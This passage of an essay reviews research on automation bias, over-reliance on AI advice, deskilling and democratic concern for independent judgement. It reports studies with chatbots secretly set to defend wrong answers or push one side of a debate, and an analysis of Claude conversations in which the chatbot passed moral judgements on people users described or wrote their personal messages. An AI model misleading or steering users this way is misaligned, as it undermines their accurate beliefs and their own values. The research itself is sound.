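In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure these errors in simple flight simulators. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without a computer aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 volunteers flew a basic simulator, half with the aid, which monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and half with the instruments alone. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told the aided students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

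Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events that the computer failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97%. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students with the aid followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Both groups had the same instruments, but the students with the aid had apparently begun to use the computer in place of them. These figures cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they do not show that people are generally better off without aids.

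In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh examined how a system's pattern of failures affects the people who monitor it. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to notice when the routine missed a fault. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the variable routine detected about 82% of its failures, but those with the constant routine detected only about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, sooner than the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described. When monitoring was the volunteers' only task, the gap disappeared and they detected failures well in both conditions.

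In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from the one that seems to be running well on its own. If nothing goes wrong, this seems safe, and the person checks even less often. Attention also helps explain errors of commission by people who do check, because they may look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training could not easily overcome them.

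But missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a gauge that rarely shows a fault doesn't need constant checking, and that someone who checks it as often as they should will still miss some faults. This objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which did not establish how often the volunteers should have checked. It is a weaker defence of the students who followed the computer even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

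### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

A person who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. To attribute the mistake to the advice, researchers need to know what the person would otherwise have decided. Rosbach and colleagues therefore first asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue without help. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

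This allowed them to identify cases in which an expert was right alone, the AI was wrong, and the expert was then wrong with the AI. They found 38 such cases among 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. So when experts followed the AI across the 25% line, they went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Even so, their estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

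The 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The experts must therefore have abandoned a correct judgement in more than 7% of the cases where the AI contradicted one. But pathologists' estimates can vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how many.

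Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice, which divides the distance a person moves by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure, whereas people usually give someone else's advice a weight of about 0.3. The average of two independent estimates is often better than either, so a weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily a sign of bias. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although less far.

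Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used random assignment to find out what people would have done without advice. They asked questions that have a tempting wrong answer. One well-known question of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and defend the tempting wrong answer to others.

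In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% right when they were wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

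Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person delegates part of a problem but keeps thinking about it. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice makes people less accurate, because it randomised who had the chatbot and when the chatbot was wrong. It is weaker evidence of surrender, which is a claim about how people reached their answers. The chatbot gave wrong answers that people tend to reach on their own. Someone who had already settled on the wrong answer of ten cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, would count as surrendering even though the chatbot had not changed their answer. The fall of about 14 percentage points in accuracy is therefore a better guide to the harm than the 80% of wrong answers that people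 followed.

Advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. For a supervisor, "I don't know" is often the right response, because the case can then go to someone who has time to investigate. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, however, and did not test whether the effect is as large when a system is usually right.

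In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a useful workplace system should be. People may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and still make fewer mistakes overall. If a system gets 500 of 1,000 cases wrong and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, 200 remain. If it gets 20 wrong and the supervisor catches only two, 18 remain. The second supervisor is much less vigilant, but the people affected by the decisions are better off.

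### What makes people check more or less

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several possible influences in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Bengio and colleagues cite the study in discussing risks to autonomy. Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

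About half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They objected less often than the others and missed more errors. Beck and colleagues present this as a loss of engagement, but these participants also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. This reluctance could still do harm where a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, as it might if the figure were a claimant's income.

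Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier, those who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But suspicion was an advantage in the emissions task because four in seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure 43%. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, rejecting every figure would have scored 5%.

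People's knowledge limited the errors they could catch by checking. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. This may be why a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, by contrast, people did respond to incentives combined with feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. The experiment can't show whether the money, the feedback or both made the difference. If it was the feedback, the result is less encouraging for judges and caseworkers, who may never learn which of their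 decisions were wrong.

The evidence on time pressure conflicts. When the pathologists had ten seconds per image, they moved about 54% of the way towards the AI's estimate, compared with 48% without the limit. They abandoned correct judgements equally often, 19 times in each condition, but in those cases their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with a 30-second limit were less accurate whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but they followed its wrong answers about as often as people without a limit. Earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite also conflict. A deadline leaves people less time to check advice, but also less time to ask for it and read it, so it may increase reliance mainly when the advice is already on the screen.

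Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies used online workers who had no knowledge of the task, no stake in it and a reason to finish quickly, so their results may exaggerate how much professionals over-rely on AI. But experiments with experts may understate it, because the experts know they are being studied and rarely have hundreds of similar cases waiting.

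It is less clear whether holding people accountable makes them check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Perhaps careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable, in which case an employer could not make other pilots as careful by assigning them responsibility. In a later experiment, holding students accountable for their performance did reduce errors.

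### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that they should accept, which researchers call under-reliance. The lack of knowledge that leads people to miss errors can also lead them to reject sound advice. One of the correct figures in the emissions experiment looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

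Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgement. This "algorithm aversion" does not always appear. In the emissions experiment, people who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the later figures much as other participants did.

Under-reliance can also cause errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants in the ordinary condition who rarely or never used the chatbot correctly answered 48% of the questions where it would have given them the right answer. More frequent users correctly answered 77% of these questions. An official in a benefits office can wrongly refuse a valid claim by overriding a correct recommendation, just as they can by accepting an incorrect one.

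Urging people to be more suspicious may replace one kind of error with another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) analyses checking with signal detection theory, which treats how well a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from how readily they reject any output. People who become readier to reject outputs catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they have to become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

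### Telling justified acceptance from over-reliance

When an officer approves a correct recommendation, the record looks the same whether or not the officer read the file. Agreement rates across many cases can be just as uninformative. Suppose two officers review the same 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and each approves 90, for an agreement rate of 90%. One rejects the ten wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes. The other rejects ten correct ones and approves all ten wrong ones, making 20 mistakes.

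*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, and eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows whether people can distinguish good advice from bad, since someone can be accurate by copying an accurate system. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show this either, because people sometimes follow systems they distrust. Asking them afterwards what they checked is also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected indications that had not been there.

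A better method is to record a person's judgement before they see the advice, and compare both the judgement and the advice with the correct answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the informative cases are those where the person and the system initially disagree.

| First judgement | System's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a correct judgement (over-reliance) |
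| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their own judgement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly accepted the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice (under-reliance) |

Researchers can calculate two rates from cases in which a person's first judgement differs from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps the right answer when their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. Suppose an officer disagrees with a system 100 times, and the system is right in 60 of those cases and the officer in the other 40. If the officer switches in 45 of the 60 and keeps their answer in 30 of the 40, both rates are 75%. An officer who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative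 self-reliance of zero.

This method requires a known correct answer, which may not exist for a contested judgement such as how much risk justifies detaining someone. Asking for a first judgement may also change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically than workers who see the recommendation first. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some form of this procedure, and 20 used novices, so their results may not apply to offices where professionals see the system's answer first.

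The more accurate a system becomes, the less can be learned about its users' own judgement from their results. Peh and colleagues quantify this for tests in which people may use AI. If someone who simply submits the AI's output succeeds at rate c, and the person taking the test succeeds at rate P, the test provides only a fraction, 1 − c/P, of the information about that person that it would provide if copying never worked. If copying succeeds 95% of the time and a skilled reviewer succeeds 97% of the time, the fraction is about 2%. An employer would learn very little about such a reviewer from ordinary results, and would have to include cases that the AI is known to get wrong or test the reviewer's understanding with the AI switched off.

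## How reliance on AI affects skills and values over time

Tests with the AI switched off can also show whether working with it has changed the person. Such changes can last after the advice stops and affect decisions made without AI, whereas accepting a wrong recommendation affects only one decision.

A benefits officer with twenty years' experience who starts using an AI system to assess claims may get worse at assessing them without it. A recruit who has always had the system may never acquire the skill. Another officer may judge claims as well as ever but lose the confidence to overrule the system. Officers may also come to use the system's criteria for which claims are deserving, without having decided to. Losing skill or confidence reduces a person's competence, and an unnoticed shift in values threatens their authenticity.

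People may do worse when an AI tool is taken away only because the tool was helping them. To show that they have lost a skill, researchers have to compare their unaided work with their unaided work from before they used AI. To show that they failed to learn, researchers need a similar group who practised without AI. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with AI prompts, and gave shorter and more generic feedback once the prompts were removed. They acknowledge that the students may have returned to their usual standard rather than lost skill.

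### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, in a Lancet journal) provides the best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The doctors therefore still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the system was introduced.

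Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues give the drop as 6%, but it is 6 percentage points. In relative terms the rate fell by about 21%, so the doctors may have missed adenomas in roughly one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be quite small or much larger. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

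But nobody randomised the doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations, up from 795 in an earlier period of about the same length. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The drop was also largest in the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

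The results of the examinations done with AI are harder to explain. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, which is also below the rate before the system was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. A change in workload or patients could also have lowered both rates.

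Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think they may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse of attention harms patients just as much, but it should be quicker to reverse.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed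 significantly from its first.

The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

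Other results are more favourable to AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, although it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It is therefore too early to say that AI deskills experienced doctors, although one observational study suggests that it can, at least while they continue to use it.

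### Practising with AI

Failure to learn is easier to test, because researchers can randomly choose who practises with AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and some without AI. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely removed this harm, but students who had used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

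Much shorter use can also affect performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 12 fraction problems. Some participants worked with a chatbot that already had each solution. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

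That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. Someone who could not do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In a second experiment, the researchers based the exclusions on a test everyone took before anyone was given AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the first experiment, people with AI also skipped more of the final problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. In the second, this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

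Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

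The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think working through these errors taught people how the library behaves. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators.

The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

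| What the programmers did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
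| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible. Two people who let the AI write their code still learned a lot, apparently because they then asked how the code worked.

Newer coding agents leave less for the programmer to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game for a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines. Students with the agent built a better game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as what a particular piece was for. Novices with the agent also produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so a teacher or employer who looked only at the code would not have seen the difference.

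All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from a more complete game. Balepur and colleagues report that these students did worse once the comparison was adjusted for the quality of the first version. This adjustment needs some caution because the agent had affected that quality. A student who built a good game without the agent was probably a better programmer than one who built an equally good game with it.

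### When people learn more with AI

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

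Most of the students who used AI worked with it, often asking it to explain concepts, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The students also knew that they would face a test and that their pay depended on how they did. In the fractions experiments, by contrast, pay did not depend on correct answers, and 61% of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. Shen and Tamkin had told their programmers to work as fast as they could. Whether people learn from AI may depend on whether they have a reason to learn or only need to finish the task, which is what many jobs reward.

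*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants in several of these trials chose how to use the AI. The more curious or able ones may have asked for explanations and would have learned more anyway, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects people's skills or that asking for answers harms them. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows signs of this self-selection. People who had access to the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had no chatbot. Since neither group had used AI, the difference probably comes from who chose not to use it.

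*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty. People who chose AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had declined it. But people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to choose help. The school experiment is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided who got hints and who could get answers.

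The effect may also depend on what people already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. An experienced lawyer can compare the draft with what they would have written and learn from the difference, whereas a junior lawyer may not know which parts of the draft are good.

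### What happens over months and years

An hour-long experiment can show that people learned less during it, but not whether they would catch up later when they needed the skill, whether small losses add up over a career, or what happens to people who have never worked without AI. Most of these trials also used models that are now out of date. Current systems can do more of the work and can probably teach better.

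Records of people's work over years can help show how reliance on AI affects skills, though they make it harder to identify causes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite student competitions. One explanation is that such competitions select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. But some of the users who improved more slowly may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest or getting stuck.

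Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose to measure long-term change by testing people at intervals with the AI off:

rate of change = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

A radiologist whose score falls from 80% to 74% over two years has lost an average of three percentage points a year. To attribute this loss to AI, researchers would also need scores from similar radiologists who had not used it, since skills can change with age, workload or the mix of patients. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a simulation, so they assumed the rate of skill loss instead of measuring it.

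Surveys cover far more kinds of work than experiments do, but they are weak evidence of deskilling. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking and hand over more mental work to technology. Shen and Tamkin note that such a survey may not capture cause and effect. People who dislike thinking problems through may be more drawn to AI. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, so age could also explain some of the link.

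### Losing confidence in one's own judgement

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of how 319 knowledge workers used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Many said their effort had moved from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work. Engineers observed the same change from operator to supervisor in factories and cockpits.

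The survey suggests that people's confidence affects how closely they check AI output, but it does not show that anyone lost a skill. It relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought, and someone who puts less effort into a routine email may still be able to write a difficult one.

Buijsman and colleagues cite research on doctors who became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on decision support. They also cite interviews in which financial professionals said they knew less about their customers as they relied more on such systems. They call a loss of confidence "metacognitive deskilling", because people get worse at judging their own judgement.

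It is sometimes reasonable for people to lose confidence in their own judgement. A doctor who learns that a system diagnoses a disease better than they do ought to become less sure of themselves when the two disagree. This becomes harmful when the doctor's confidence falls further than their ability warrants, or falls on every kind of question. They may then defer to the system even when they have information that the system lacks. An employer who tested only the doctor's unaided diagnoses would miss this problem, since the doctor might still get them right.

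### Taking on an assistant's opinions

An AI assistant can influence people's opinions as well as how well they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side. People who had the assistant were more likely to argue for its side in the post. In a survey afterwards, their stated opinions had also moved towards that side, and most had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

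Because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants, this is good evidence that the suggestions changed what people said they believed. It is less clear how much the change matters. The survey came straight after the writing, so the effect may have faded by the next day. People can also persuade themselves by writing an argument, whoever suggested it. And the researchers built the assistant to be one-sided on a question about which many people have no firm view. A person's religion or their opinion on abortion would presumably be harder to change.

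People can change their opinions without losing authenticity. They do so when they read a newspaper or argue with a friend, and they would have little independent judgement if they never did. The writing assistant is troubling because people had no reason to be on their guard. Readers of an opinion column know that its author wants to persuade them, but someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence to save typing hasn't agreed to hear an argument, and may later remember the thought as their own.

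An AI assistant can influence particular judgements even after people stop using it. Di Santi and Florida cite experimental work in which people who had used biased AI recommendations repeated the bias in later decisions they made alone. If a benefits office switched off a biased system, the bias might not immediately disappear from its decisions, because the officers would have learned it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, the chatbot passed firm moral judgement on a person the user had described. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

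Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. With more than a billion people using AI, even a very low rate could mean many such conversations. Signs of disempowerment became more common over the period studied, although the people using the chatbot, and what they used it for, may also have changed. Users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than others, so a company that trained its models to earn high ratings might encourage the harmful behaviour.

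The analysis measures only the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user believed beforehand or did next. A user who copies a message word for word may have known what they wanted to say but been unable to put it into words. A study of separate conversations could also easily miss the problem of someone who has asked the chatbot to settle every quarrel for a year.

### When losing a skill means losing autonomy

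Most of these studies measure performance, and worse performance does not always mean less autonomy. An adult who gets worse at fractions after using a chatbot can use a calculator. The loss may be more serious for a twelve-year-old, because algebra builds on fractions and the child has not yet decided whether to pursue anything that requires algebra.

Losing a skill reduces people's autonomy when they need that skill to tell whether their decisions serve their own purposes. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, because people can easily look up the exact wording of a command, and tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it. Forgetting a command matters little, but a programmer who can't find errors has to trust that the AI's program does what they intended.

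Better automatic checks will only partly solve this problem. They reduce the need for human skill where there is a clear standard of success. Programmers, for example, already run tests to see whether code behaves as it should, and a second AI system can look for mistakes in the first one's work. But somebody still has to decide what the tests should cover, and no test can settle whether a claimant's reason for missing an appointment was good enough. To check an AI system's decisions in work like this, people need to be able to judge the cases themselves.

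The colonoscopy results show that deskilling can be serious for reasons that have little to do with the autonomy of the person who loses the skill. If doctors miss more adenomas, more patients may develop cancer, which would be bad even if every doctor had freely chosen to rely on the AI. The doctors also lose some autonomy within their field if they want to find cancers early and have become less able to. But the patients have far more at stake, and they had no say in whether the doctors kept their skills.

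### How skill loss and reliance can reinforce each other

People who lose skill may become worse at checking an AI system's work, which may lead them to rely on it more. They then get less practice and lose more skill.

Some evidence supports each of these steps. The learning experiments show that people who let AI do the work can learn less. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that people with less knowledge miss more errors, and the less experienced pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the AI.

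None of these studies followed the same people through the whole cycle, and the cycle need not continue indefinitely. People who know little sometimes reject good advice rather than accept bad advice. Complaints from customers or patients can reveal mistakes and make supervisors more careful. Many people also do some of their work without AI, which may keep their skills from falling below a certain level.

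The cycle is hardest to notice when supervisors judge a system by the mistakes they catch. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong, and an officer catches 30 of the mistakes. A few years later, the system makes just as many mistakes, but the officer has become less skilled and catches only 15. Because the officer now sees half as many mistakes, they may reasonably conclude that the system has improved and needs less checking.

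Now suppose the provider changes the system and it starts making mistakes on 100 of every 1,000 claims. If the officer still catches 30% of the mistakes, they will find 30, the same number as in the first year. The office's records would show no change, although the number of claimants with an uncorrected mistake would have risen from 20 to 70.

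## Why democracies treat the loss of independent judgement as a public concern

The claimants whose mistakes nobody corrected did not choose to rely on AI. They depend on the officer's judgement, so the state has an obvious reason to care about it. Its reason is less obvious when adults rely on AI in their own affairs. Someone who lets a chatbot plan every holiday may get worse at planning holidays, but most people would say this is nobody else's business.

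Four arguments support treating the loss of independent judgement as a public matter. They concern what the state owes each person, how officials should use their power, what citizens need to govern themselves, and what happens when many people take the same advice. The arguments support different kinds of rules, so it matters which succeed.

### The capacity to run one's own life

One argument starts from respect for persons:

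1. People have an important interest in running their lives by their own values, and a state that respects them takes that interest seriously.
2. They can run their own lives only if they have capacities such as understanding, reasoning and self-control.
3. Reliance on AI can weaken these capacities or keep them from developing.
4. People often cannot protect the capacities by themselves, because the loss is gradual and hard to notice.
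5. So the state has a reason to help protect them.

Other reasons may outweigh this one, but democracies already act on something like the first two premises. They make children go to school, partly so that they can later make their own choices, and they ban some sales techniques that exploit people's confusion. The evidence for the third premise is mixed, so it is safer to claim that some ways of using AI weaken some capacities. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in their exam, but the undergraduates who could use AI to study an unfamiliar topic learned more than the others.

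Critics object that this kind of protection is paternalistic, meaning that the state overrides people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) shows why someone who values independent judgement might still oppose it. Mill thought that people who let others choose their way of life leave their best faculties unused, but also that the state may not force adults to do something merely because it would be better for them. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because it gives up all later freedom to choose. Relying on a chatbot differs because the user can stop at any time, although someone who has lost a skill may find stopping harder than they expected.

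A better reply is that many rules protect people's judgement without overriding it. Suppose a budgeting app recommends savings accounts. A law requiring the app to disclose which banks had paid for a recommendation would help users apply their own values, while a law limiting how many questions they could ask it each week would override their choice. The objection has little force against the disclosure rule, though it is strong against the limit. It also does not apply to young children, whom Mill excluded from his principle.

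Apps influence people even when governments leave them alone. The National Ethics Councils Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) states that digital systems "partake in determining human behavior", and that efficiency and market forces alone should not guide such technologies. If companies already shape people's choices, a government that does nothing has not kept those choices free, though it does not follow that the government would shape them better.

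Companies can also point out that their users consent, which matters a good deal when people know roughly what they are agreeing to and could refuse. But most people who wrote with the biased assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did not notice its bias, so they could hardly have consented to its influence. And an employee whose colleagues all work faster with AI may have little practical freedom to work without it. By contrast, an adult who knows that satellite navigation weakens their sense of direction and uses it anyway has made a reasonable decision, and respect for persons gives the state no reason to interfere.

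### Power that somebody can answer for

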